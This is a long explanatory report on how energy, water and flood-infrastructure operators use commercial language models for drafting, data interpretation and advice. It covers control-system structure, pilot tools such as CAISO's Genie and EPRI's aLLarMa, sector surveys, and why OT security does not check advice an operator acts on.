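# Reliance on commercial language models in critical infrastructure operations

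## Control systems, operators and language models

Power grids, water works and flood defences run on industrial control systems. Their operators can now also use general-purpose language models on an office computer or a phone. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests. A commercial LLM is one that an outside company sells as a general service rather than building it for a particular plant. Such a model usually has no connection to pumps or breakers, but it can still affect them when an operator acts on its answers.

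At a hypothetical sewage pumping station, two pumps lift sewage from an underground chamber, the wet well, to a treatment plant. At 3 a.m. on a wet night, a high-level alarm appears in the control room. The first pump is running, but the sewage has reached 2.2 metres and is still rising, and the second pump will start only at 2.5 metres. The operator, alone on shift, describes the alarm to a chatbot on the office computer beside the control screens and asks what to do. The chatbot lists some likely causes (heavy inflow, a worn impeller, a partly blocked discharge pipe) and suggests lowering the level at which the second pump starts. The operator changes that level from 2.5 to 2.1 metres on the control screen, and a few seconds later the second pump is running.

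The scene is invented, and there is little direct evidence of how often anything like it happens, but its elements are fairly ordinary. Stephen Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, an introduction to control-network design from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, notes that operations staff may have a separate business computer for email and the internet. *The Operator's New Co-Pilot* (Zito and Wagner, 2026), a set of training slides for wastewater operators from the software vendor Trinnex, describes chat assistants as AI "already in your pocket" that is useful for paperwork but should not be trusted on numbers.

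### From the screen to the pump and back

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of business computing. The core of OT is the industrial control system (ICS), which consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run a process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop on which an ICS depends. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker changes the process.

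The pumping station may be miles from the control room, so the operator's command travels through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which operators use to monitor and control dispersed equipment. The operator's screen passes the new set point to a control server, which sends it by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the station. The PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers by fixed logic. It replaces the old set point of 2.5 with 2.1. On its next cycle, it compares the new set point with the level in the well and starts the second pump because the level is higher.

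The measurement comes back along the same path. The level sensor sends a signal to the PLC, and the control server collects the reading the next time it polls the station. NIST gives five and sixty seconds as example polling intervals, so the figure on the operator's screen can be a minute old. The server also stores readings in a historian, a database of past process data.

On a power grid, the command follows much the same route but might end at a circuit breaker instead of a pump. A protective relay at a substation can also act on its local programming, without an instruction from the control centre.

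No step on this path transmits the reason for a change along with the number. The PLC receives 2.1 whether the figure came from the operating manual, a colleague or a chatbot.

### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s, sorts an industrial site's equipment into layers by function.

| Level | What sits there | Example from the pumping scene |
|---|---|---|
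| 0 | Field devices | The level sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at the station |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process | An operator screen at the station |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | The historian |
| 4 | Business network at a site | The office computer |
| 5 | Enterprise network | The utility's email server |

The boundary between OT and IT runs between levels 3 and 4. Mathezer advises that the internet should not be accessible below level 4, which is why the operator in the scene had to turn from one computer to another. Sources differ slightly on which systems belong at which level. Mathezer puts a control room at level 2 if it serves one process and higher if it serves a site or region, while the US and Australian cyber agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, list all of SCADA at level 2. Those two agencies, which led the December 2025 joint government guidance on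 AI in OT, also sort AI by level. They place predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where the LLMs may work on data exported from the control network. A public chatbot runs on its provider's servers, outside all six levels.

The model was never intended for security. Critics add that remote connections and cloud services have broken up its hierarchy, and Mathezer concedes that a true "air gap", with no connection between OT and IT, is now rare. He still finds the levels useful for deciding where to put protections, and most guidance on OT security assumes some version of them.

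### Security and functional safety

OT security protects the control system against interference. Much of it involves keeping networks apart. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot reach a controller at level 1 directly. Some sites also install a unidirectional gateway, which lets data pass one way only. Access control limits who may log in and what they may change. NIST recommends separate accounts for the business and control networks, and leaving the physical key switch on a PLC in the "Run" position except while someone is programming it. Monitoring means looking for traffic or device behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. It works better in OT than in an office because control traffic is repetitive and predictable.

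Operational technology (OT) also has different priorities from office IT. Although a business can usually tolerate a server restart, a water works often cannot tolerate restarting a controller, and its engineers may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT. It ranks human safety first, followed by the integrity and availability of the system, and then the confidentiality of its data.

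Functional safety is a separate discipline that deals with whether the process can hurt people or damage property, whatever the cause. Its simplest tool is the interlock, automatic logic that blocks or reverses an action when a process condition is unsafe. In the wet well, for example, a low-level switch stops both pumps before they run dry. Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that a fault in one does not disable the other. According to NIST, these systems are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a small pumping station may have only a few interlocks.

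In October 2025, protective logic shut down a unit with GE Vernova controls. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) traced the shutdown to a compressor bleed valve. The controller's command to the valve fell from 100 to 40, but the valve did not move and its measured position stayed near 97. A protection signal that detects this mismatch triggered the shutdown without an operator having to notice the problem.

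Safety and security overlap where an attacker could disable a safety function. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* notes that the second edition of IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, made a security risk assessment of the safety system mandatory; a separate standard, IEC 62443, covers control system security in general. The distinction between safety and security is less clear for AI. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that infrastructure organisations were unsure how to tell AI safety from AI security and which guidance to apply.

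The operator's change from 2.5 to 2.1 metres would be acceptable under both disciplines, because an authorised person made it from the right screen and the value is within the permitted range. But if the second pump stops at 2.0 metres, the change cuts the gap between its starting and stopping levels from half a metre to ten centimetres. The pump may then switch on and off many times an hour, which wears the motor. No interlock will prevent this unless somebody foresaw it and programmed a limit on starts.

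### How a language model produces an answer

The chatbot in the scene did not have the stop level because the operator had not typed it in. Knowing roughly what the model does helps explain why it answered anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build an LLM in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever its output is wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The finished model is a very large set of numbers that captures patterns in the text.

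The model answers a question by generating tokens, each a word or part of a word, one at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. After "lower the start level of the", it might give "second" a probability of 0.6 and "lag" (the trade term for the second pump) 0.3. This procedure does not look up facts. If a chatbot has web search or a set of documents attached, the text it retrieves is added to the question, but the model still generates the reply token by token.

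The picking step is the main reason why the same question can get different answers. Developers usually build in some randomness, so that a token with a probability of 0.3 gets picked some of the time, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to the load on the provider's servers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one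 is picked. Engineers can remove this effect, though the model then runs somewhat slower and its answers, while repeatable, can still be wrong.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes much of the problem to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The company wrote in it that GPT-5, its 2025 model, still hallucinated, but significantly less than earlier models.

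Lowering the second pump's start level is a sensible thing to try at many pumping stations, so the model's advice was not a hallucination. But the model had no information about this particular station, and control systems vary more between sites than an outsider might expect. Fu and Gabriel state that no two power plants have identical configurations. At one gas-fired plant, they mapped the logic of seven controllers and got a network of 221,406 elements. The printed logic of a single turbine controller ran to 6,979 pages, and one block name, RUNG_1, appeared in more than 150 different places. Owners keep such material private, so a general model's training data will rarely include it.

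Some relevant information is not in any document. Zito and Wagner remind their operators that the AI has no information about the weekend mechanic who always leaves a manual valve cracked open, or about Basin 3 running cold in January. An operator can include such details in the question, but must first realise that they affect the answer.

### Who runs the model, and what it can reach

"Asking the AI" can refer to several different arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines one or more models with a chat window, web access and other software. For a utility, the practical differences are who runs the system and what it can access or control.

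Anyone with an account can use a public chatbot. When staff use one for work, the utility has no contract covering that use and may not know about it. With a company-licensed service, the utility pays for access, agrees terms on data with the provider and can often attach its own manuals. Both services may run the same underlying model on the provider's computers.

Running a model on site keeps the plant's data there. This generally requires an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer lets others download. Fu and Gabriel, who work for the turbine maker GE Vernova, describe an assistant run this way at two gas-fired plants whose rules forbid operational data from leaving the site. It helps engineers trace an alarm or a shutdown back through the control logic and cannot write to the control system. Conventional software retrieves the relevant logic, and the LLM mostly explains it.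 The answers still vary in wording and can contain errors. This is a documented use of an LLM in plant operations, but the tool was purpose-built, so it is only weak evidence of how a general chatbot would perform.

Utilities may also buy equipment that contains AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and they urge buyers to ask for a way to switch it off. Their example is a predictive model that forecasts the behaviour of grid frequency. Predictive AI has long been used in infrastructure, as CSET points out, while chatbots and agents are new.

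An agent is a system that can take actions itself, with limited human oversight. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an agent for a grid control room and tests it on a digital twin (a software replica) of the Greek transmission network. The language model can choose only from an approved list of analysis tools, and the operator must explicitly approve any action with side effects. These rules held in all 1,416 runs of a study with four models, which is good evidence that software can confine an agent to approved tools. The runs did not measure whether operators approve the right actions.

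Zito and Wagner want engineering sign-off, formal change control and a vote of the utility's board for AI that writes to a PLC. For an AI recommendation, they ask only for a certified operator's review.

That review is the last check in advisory use, where the model only informs a person, who decides and acts. From here on, this report covers advisory use of commercial LLMs, with agents and purpose-built assistants included for comparison. The settings are energy (power plants and grids), water (supply, treatment and sewerage) and climate-related infrastructure. Climate-related infrastructure here means works that hold back, store or release water in response to the weather, such as reservoirs, river barriers, storm-water tanks and the pumps that drain low-lying land. This is not an official category; the US government's list of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors includes energy, dams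 and water, but not climate. Operators of these works might ask a model how far to draw a reservoir down before a storm, or when to close a flood gate.

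## What operators use language models for

The operator at the pumping station asked the chatbot what the alarm meant and what to do about it. Utilities also use language models to draft text, which is the best documented of these three uses. Most of this drafting is office work. The tools closest to control-room work are pilots, demonstrations and research projects, and most are purpose-built rather than public chatbots.

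Operators' uses of language models can usefully be divided into office and operational uses, depending on whether someone changes what equipment does because of the model's answer. Writing a summary for the board is an office use. Helping to decide whether a power line can go out of service tomorrow is an operational use, even if the person who decides never touches a control screen. Writing procedures is harder to classify because a procedure affects equipment only once a crew follows it.

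### Interpreting data

For help with data, an operator gives the model a list of alarms, a page of the shift log or a request to take equipment out of service. The model returns a shorter list, a likely cause or a similar past event. The operator may have only minutes to act on the answer during a live alarm, but planned maintenance can allow days.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation with utilities among its members, has built an assistant called aLLarMa. The slides for EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) show it answering typed questions about grid alarms. A user might ask which alarms are chattering, or repeatedly switching on and off. The tool returns a table, a diagram of the connected equipment and a written explanation, which an "expert mode" shortens for experienced staff. A utility can run aLLarMa on its own server, or even a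 laptop, with an open-weight model and no internet connection. It can also run the tool in a private cloud that sends requests to a commercial model, so where the data goes depends on how the utility sets up the tool.

EPRI states that the design keeps operational data separate from the language model. It also states that the guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but the slides give no error rates to support this. Ordinary software can guarantee that the table matches the alarm database, but a language model still writes the explanation, which can be wrong even when the table is correct. Anyone can try the demonstration online, but EPRI does not report that any control room has adopted it.

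The same slides include an example that uses ChatGPT, a general-purpose service. EPRI's engineers gave it a screenshot of an electrical waveform, and it diagnosed a single-phase fault, which affects one of the three phases of the supply. They also gave it the raw numbers behind some voltage curves, which it plotted and explained. This is technically close to the pumping scene, because a commercial model interpreted a picture of what equipment was doing. But it was a prototype assistant for simulation software, and no operator was waiting for its answer before operating equipment.

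The most detailed case of data interpretation comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the high-voltage grid for about 80% of the state. An "outage" here means that a piece of equipment is out of service, usually for maintenance, not that there is a blackout. Owners of power lines and plants ask CAISO to approve taking equipment out of service, and its staff must work out whether the grid can run without it. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported in July 2025 that CAISO handles hundreds of outages a day. Staff read each request, look up past cases and operating procedures, enter figures into the grid software and calculate the effect.

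CAISO's pilot tool, Genie, supplied by its software vendor OATI, uses several agents. One reads a maintenance request and any attached free-text notes, compares them with CAISO's dictionary of operating terms, and flags discrepancies. Another searches old outage records for similar equipment, locations and procedures. Others write nightly summaries for the departments involved. Genie can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find the few relevant documents among hundreds of PDFs and point to the paragraphs that matter. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, gives the example of asking which maintenance requests could limit Path 66, a major transmission route, the following day. The answer should cite particular requests and procedures so that the operator can check it.

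Genie is a private tool whose models run in OATI's data centres, where CAISO's outage data was already stored. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that its suggestions "will remain advisory" and that operators keep the final decision. The tool can still affect operations. If Genie and the reviewer both miss a conflict between requests to take two lines out of service, both lines may be out on the same afternoon.

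In July 2025, CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to have the pilot inside CAISO's outage software by December. The first measure of success was to be time saved, so CAISO had to find out how long a review took without Genie. A faster review can be less careful, so a useful trial would also count missed conflicts. As of December 2026, the results do not appear to be public. In a review of the year dated 7 December, California ISO (2026) listed "artificial intelligence readiness" among its control-centre investments and said it was positioned to adopt future capabilities. That sounds more like preparation than daily use, but it is weak evidence about Genie in particular.

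### Drafting procedures and work instructions

Drafting procedures and other documents is slower than answering questions about alarms. An engineer or supervisor gives the model an old version, a manual or some notes, and has days or weeks to correct the draft before anyone relies on it. The extra time helps, but a mistake that remains in a procedure can affect every crew that follows it until somebody notices, rather than just one night's work, as a bad answer about an alarm would.

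DC Water, the water and sewer utility of Washington, DC, was early to try a general-purpose chatbot for this kind of work. Its innovation director gave a training session to about 18% of the workforce in May 2023, and 45 employees, or 3.7% of the staff, then asked to learn more (Bornhofen 2024, *DC Water's Journey to Gen AI*). They formed a "community of practice" to test ChatGPT and teach their colleagues.

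DC Water wrote the group a 27-page user guide on ethical use, privacy and how to verify an answer's reliability, with sample prompts and examples from the utility's own work. By August 2023, the group had identified thirteen possible applications. The ones Bornhofen names include customer support, help with computer code, financial analysis, finding records for freedom-of-information requests, industry research and drafting action plans. Only the last two relate closely to operations, and the account includes no example of anyone changing a pump or valve as a result.

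Bornhofen reports time savings, lower costs and enthusiastic staff, but calls the results preliminary. They come from the 45 volunteers, the people most likely to enjoy the tool, and he notes that the sample was not random. He found that the hardest part was spreading the tool beyond this group, because many employees struggled to switch from their usual methods to ChatGPT.

*An AI series* (2026), an article from the American Water Works Association, reports that nearly 70% of DC Water's employees use AI tools, including agents. If the headcount has stayed about the same, that is more than 800 people. One agent in the human resources department keeps track of whom to contact and follows up with them "from start to finish". Another, which staff call Felicia Forms, finds forms. The legal and government affairs teams use agents to summarise long documents. The article does not name the product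 or say who hosts it. Its examples are all administrative, so the 70% figure gives little indication of how AI is used in the treatment plant.

DC Water began an AI and data plan in September 2025, two years after it had written a user guide. By then it had AI projects in operations, finance, human resources and customer service, but no shared strategy or oversight for them, according to *From Data Chaos to AI Readiness*.

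Some drafting and document work is more closely tied to plant operations. Water Online's *How GenAI Is Supercharging Digital Transformation For Rural Water Utilities* (2025) describes a research project, led by AWWA and partners, in which more than 20 utilities are testing generative AI. Some small towns want to digitize handwritten logs, and some larger systems are building chatbots to answer expert questions. The article comes from a software vendor and gives no results. There is better evidence that language models can transcribe such records. *AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* (2025), a research paper on drinking water, cites a test on documents from a Danish water utility. A language model that also reads images made roughly one-ninth as many word errors as an older text-recognition program, and it could read handwritten notes. Operators could still miss an error such as a misread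 digit in an old valve setting, because the wrong digit would look as clean in the transcript as the right one.

Nuclear plants have an unusually large amount of documentation to search. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would install Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, on computers at the site. The tool is meant to help staff find information in the plant's technical documents and does not control the reactor. Search still matters to operations, because a work instruction based on the wrong revision of a document can be wrong.

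EPRI's Raphson is an assistant for grid planning studies. An engineer describes a study, and Raphson proposes a scope of work for approval, runs simulations and writes the report. It can use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a model on the utility's own machines. EPRI is experimenting with a version for the protective relays in substations. That agent's listed tasks include checking that relays act in the right order and updating their settings. If an engineer loads those settings into real relays, the language model will have influenced how the grid responds to a fault, perhaps months later and even if no one in the control room used it.

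### Advising on a decision

In the third use, someone describes the current situation to the model and asks what to do. The person on shift may act on the answer within minutes. This use affects equipment most directly, but the evidence for it is the thinnest.

Several of the tools above have started to move from explaining to recommending. EPRI lists "basic suggested actions" among aLLarMa's updates for 2026, and CAISO wants Genie to recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. This change can arrive as a software update, so a utility that approved an alarm assistant because it only explained alarms would need to notice when an update added recommendations.

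*AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* is a research case study of how drinking water companies respond to incidents such as discoloured water or contamination, when they have to act quickly and also satisfy their regulator. The researchers built chatbots on regulatory reports so that staff could ask about earlier events and the actions that followed. For example, someone facing brown water in one district could ask how companies had dealt with similar cases. The answers depend on what the reports contain, and the reports record what companies did, which may not have been the best response. The researchers suggest that later versions could simulate responses and draft messages to customers.

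*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that funds AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Two other purpose-built tools are eGridGPT, a research prototype for grid control rooms, and the gas-plant assistant that Fu and Gabriel built to trace shutdowns.

No operator in these cases asked a public chatbot about a live alarm, but it may still happen. The control system does not record why an operator makes a change, so this use would leave little trace unless the operator mentioned it.

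| Case | What the model does | Who runs the model | Contact with operations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Water, first trial | Research, drafts, analysis | OpenAI (ChatGPT, a general-purpose service) | None described | 45 staff in 2023 |
| DC Water, later tools | Summaries, forms, follow-up messages | Not stated | None described | Nearly 70% of staff in 2026 |
| Genie | Checks outage requests, suggests next steps | OATI, in its own data centres | Through the operator who reviews the request | Pilot in 2025; no public results |
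| aLLarMa | Explains alarms, suggests basic actions | The utility, or a commercial model through a private cloud | Through the operator, if a utility adopts it | Public demonstration in 2026 |
| Diablo Canyon | Finds technical documents | The plant, on site | Through the staff who use the documents | Announced in 2024 |

### Reservoirs, floods and wildfires

All of these cases come from electricity and drinking water. There is much less evidence about reservoirs, flood warning and the power cuts that utilities make to prevent wildfires, and most of it concerns rules, research or other kinds of AI.

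The US Department of the Interior, whose Bureau of Reclamation operates many large dams, sent all its bureaus a *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* in February 2026. The policy shows that the department expects staff to use these tools, but it is not evidence that they use them to operate dams.

*AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* cites a study that used language models to generate realistic daily rainfall and reservoir levels. Forecasting models trained on the enlarged data set became more accurate. Such a forecasting model could one day inform a decision to release water from a reservoir, but the language model would be used only beforehand, to generate training data.

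Wildfire work seems to rely more on image analysis than on chatbots. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports, for example, that the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data and manage the vegetation near its lines. EPRI has also built Watt the Forecast, an application for viewing weather over the grid.

How commonly flood-gate operators use language models is an open question. It is plausible that they do, because they deal with alarms, procedures and difficult decisions, just as pumping-station operators do, and have access to the same chatbots.

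### What the surveys show

Surveys of the sector show extensive use of AI. They are less helpful for determining what it is used for, because they tend to group very different tools together and their respondents tend to be managers rather than operators.

In March 2026, S&P Global (2026) published a survey of IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies. Generative AI was "fully integrated" across the organisation at 35% of the companies, and agentic AI at 27%. The most popular general use was summarisation, at 78%. Among utilities, 75% had applied AI to predictive maintenance and 74% to forecasting energy demand, but those are largely jobs for conventional predictive models. The published article gives no sample size, and "fully integrated" could mean anything from a chatbot for every employee to AI software in every department.

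Respondents to the same survey classed 37% of the past year's AI projects as successfully deployed and 34% as terminated, including 9% that companies had shut down after deployment. In the wider survey population, the termination rate was 26%. About a quarter of the energy projects aimed for AI to act without human intervention. That figure covers every kind of business process, so it does not show how many projects would give AI control of a plant, but it suggests that some companies are planning for more than advisory use.

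The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026. Only 100 of them worked in energy, and Grant Thornton's *Energy insights* (2026) describes their results as "directional only". Half of the energy group reported better insight for decisions as a benefit of AI. Only 17% felt ready for an independent audit of their AI controls, while 74% said that they had controls but that the evidence for them was scattered across teams, systems and vendors. These findings call for some caution because Grant Thornton sells help with this problem. The respondents were also finance chiefs, technology chiefs and other senior managers, who may know about a contract for an AI service without knowing how staff on shift use it.

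Surveys can leave out small organisations entirely. The consultancy L.E.K. surveyed more than 300 energy executives for *AI Breaks Out*, but only at companies with revenues above $50 million. Its results therefore can't be applied to a town water utility with two operators.

For their case study *Generative AI Adoption in an Energy Company*, Sami, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) spent four weeks in spring 2025 at a mid-sized Nordic energy company. They held 16 group interviews with 15 mostly senior employees, about 24 hours in all, and identified 41 proposed uses. The researchers ranked reporting as the highest priority, followed by document search and chatbots. By a generous count, half a dozen of the 41 uses concern the physical network, including fault detection in distribution lines, failure prediction and the monitoring of safety data.

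Forecasting was among the needs that staff raised most often, but it ranked fifth of six categories because the historical data was not usable. The company's reports and emails, however, were ready to use. This difference may largely explain why operators across the sector first use language models for work that already consists of text, most of which is office work. The researchers built two demonstrations, one that drafts replies to customer emails and one that searches internal documents and cites the files, but did not evaluate either in daily operation. Employees wanted AI to offer suggestions but leave decisions to people.

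None of this measures unsanctioned use, meaning the use of an AI service for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. Managers can report only the use they know about. The *Case study* of DC Water by Qatium, a water-software vendor, warns utilities without a policy or training that "people are going to use these tools anyway". As evidence, it cites a Pew Research survey of more than 10,000 US adults, in which 31% of those under 30 had used ChatGPT at work. That figure covers every occupation and does not distinguish sanctioned from unsanctioned use. It makes some unsanctioned use at utilities likely, but it does not show how much there is or whether any of it happens in control rooms.

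According to Bornhofen's account of the same utility, DC Water had trouble persuading most employees to use ChatGPT, even with training and a manual. The warning could still hold, since a few keen employees may use it in ways the rules don't yet cover while most of their colleagues need encouragement, and those few matter more for safety than the average employee does.

Better figures may come from regulators. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, Utility Dive reports. They must also disclose their policies. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that they must report twice a year and identify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. That would separate the two kinds, which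 industry surveys combine. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked their own regulator for a similar review, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. Like the surveys, these inventories will miss any chatbots that staff use without the utility's knowledge.

### Why staff turn to these tools

The most obvious reason is the amount of material operators have to go through. CAISO's outage requests peak in spring and autumn, when owners schedule most of their maintenance, and every request needs checking. *AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* repeats a common description of the water sector as "data rich but information poor", and cites an estimate that some utilities use as little as 10% of the data they collect. The rest sits in separate systems and incompatible formats. The Nordic company had more than 100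 such systems. A tool that takes a question in ordinary language and searches several systems at once is appealing, particularly to someone who would otherwise open them one by one.

Sami and colleagues found that limited resources shaped what staff wanted from AI. One employee told them, "There will not be more people to do this, maybe less." At DC Water, employees described their work before the utility introduced AI agents as tedious and repetitive. A large utility can spread such work across a department, but at a small one, the person who answers the alarm may also write the monthly report, with only a chatbot to consult at 3 a.m.

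Some operators also use language models to preserve what retiring staff know. *AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* warns that the water sector is losing its experts' unwritten knowledge as the workforce ages, and Water Online lists preserving institutional knowledge as one purpose of the rural projects. Making old logs searchable saves part of that knowledge. But the logs may never mention, for example, what the weekend mechanic knows about a particular valve, and interviewing the mechanic before retirement may be more useful than the software.

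Staff do not always choose the tool. In the S&P Global survey, 46% of energy and utility companies had acquired AI as an upgrade or add-on to an application they already used, and 45% had acquired it inside hardware. An operator may start using a language model because an upgrade added one to familiar software.

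## Why control-system security does not check advice given to a person

In the pumping-station scene, nothing in the control system could have distinguished the operator's own idea from the chatbot's. Whether this is a general weakness depends on an argument with four premises:

1. OT security checks who sends a command, from where and by what route.
2. An operator who acts on a model's advice is authorised and uses the approved route.
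3. The command therefore looks the same whether the advice was right or wrong.
4. No other safeguard reliably examines the advice.

If all four are true, only the operator's own judgement can keep bad advice from affecting the equipment. Bochman's *AI Guardrails #1* makes a similar case for water utilities. He writes that generative AI can do harm "through authorized access, under normal operating conditions", and gives the example of a model that invents a chemical dose and states it with full confidence. Bochman works for West Yost, a water consultancy, and his failure scenarios are illustrations, not incidents. Existing cybersecurity frameworks do address such failures in part, so he goes too far in claiming that they don't address them at all. None of the four premises is quite true as stated.

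Attackers who use AI against utilities are a different problem, because they have no right to be on the network and OT security exists to keep them out. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* describes intruders who used commercial models against a Mexican water utility between December 2025 and February 2026 but failed to breach its control systems.

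### Checks on the sender and checks on the command

The first premise describes most of OT security. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) lists major objectives that include restricting access to networks and devices, preventing unauthorised changes to data and detecting security incidents. Most of these depend on distinguishing people who may make a change from those who may not.

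The guide identifies human error as a threat, and its list of possible incidents includes inaccurate information that causes operators to take inappropriate action. A chatbot's wrong answer would fit that description. But the recommended protections apply mainly to information inside the control system, such as sensor readings, and the chatbot's answer appears on an office computer or a phone.

The written scope of IEC 62443, the standard for control system security, is also broad. According to ISASecure, which certifies products against the standard, the system to be secured includes the people and work processes that keep a plant running safely, as well as the technology. A utility could therefore treat consulting a chatbot as a work process that its security programme has to cover, but it would still have to work out how to check the chatbot's answers.

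Some monitoring examines what a command contains as well as who sent it. Kong and Youssef (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether an off-the-shelf language model could label messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, as normal or critical. Their "critical" class combined attacks with other safety-critical behaviour, so such a monitor could in principle flag a dangerous command from a legitimate operator. The monitor is a research design, tested on two public datasets.

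Other monitoring tracks the process itself. In February 2021, someone at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which controls acidity, from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. An employee saw the change and reversed it. City officials said that pH alarms throughout the system would have caught the change, and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, as KPBS (2021) reported. Those alarms would work equally well whether the change came from a hacker, a typing mistake or a bad answer from a chatbot.

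However, an alarm of this kind sounds only after the command has started to affect the process. *RISK* (2026), a paper on control-system failures that leave too little time to recover, points out that better detection may not help if operators no longer have the time or means to carry out the recovery procedure. Oldsmar had more than a day to respond, but opening the wrong breaker cuts off customers immediately. Alarms on unusual commands also have to tolerate normal work. The security vendor Glexia advises allowing for legitimate maintenance and operator actions, which can produce the same events as an attack. If a monitor flags every set-point change, staff will soon ignore it, but if it flags only extreme ones, it will miss a change from 2.5 to 2.1 metres.

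The first premise is therefore true of most, but not all, OT security. Some controls check the value or its effects, and they tend to catch large errors in slow processes.

### What authorisation covers

The second premise holds for routine changes, but a user who can log in may not be allowed to make every change. Stouffer and colleagues recommend giving each user only the privileges that the job requires. If the chatbot had suggested rewriting the logic that stops the pumps, an operator's account at a well-configured station would not have allowed it. Security controls would have blocked the rewrite whether the advice was good or bad. At a small utility where one person is both operator and engineer, that person may have permission to rewrite the logic.

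*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the actions that language models recommend to industrial operators, separately tests whether a recommendation stays within the operator's authority. In one case, a fault at a distillation column, the correct response is to escalate the problem, and a recommendation to adjust the plant directly fails even if it would have worked. A model that recommends too much can therefore push an operator beyond the approved role. This case is easier for security because access control can refuse the command, but access control does not check advice that stays within the operator's role.

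An operator may also be allowed to change the set point but not to consult the chatbot. Consulting it anyway does not affect the command, which still comes from the same account and screen.

### When the same command is right and wrong

The same command from an operator can be right at one time and wrong at another. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of opening the inlet valve to fill a tank, which is fine when the tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full. The words "open inlet valve" don't indicate how full the tank is.

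They prove a limit on any check that receives only the text of a command. Suppose a command is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. The check receives the same input both times, so if it always gives the same verdict, it is right once and wrong once. If it instead allows the command at random with probability *q*, it is right in the safe situation with probability *q* and in the unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected number of correct verdicts is still *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1. A more sophisticated check does no better, because the text doesn't contain the information it needs.

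Taukoor and colleagues also tested this on four small open-weight models, using 15 pairs of situations from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. A model passed a pair only if it allowed the command in the safe situation and denied it in the unsafe one. Without the machine's current readings, no model passed more than one pair, even when given the safety rules, and the few passes came from random variation. With the readings added, the four models passed 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs. A short program that applied the rules passed all 15, but the same rules had been used to define the right answers.

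The researchers wrote most of the test themselves, and current commercial models are much stronger than the ones they used, so the scores with readings are a poor guide to what a good model could do. The failure without readings is more general. A firewall that checks only the sender, destination and type of message would fail in the same way, because it has no information about how full the tank is.

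The third premise is still too strong, because some bad advice leads to a command that is visibly wrong. If the chatbot had suggested a start level of 21 metres, a check could have rejected it using only the number and the permitted range. The premise holds only when the advice is wrong but within range and the check lacks the relevant readings. A controller with the tank level and the right rule can block a command to open the valve without any information about who suggested it. It is therefore possible to stop a bad command without examining the advice, provided someone has written the rule.

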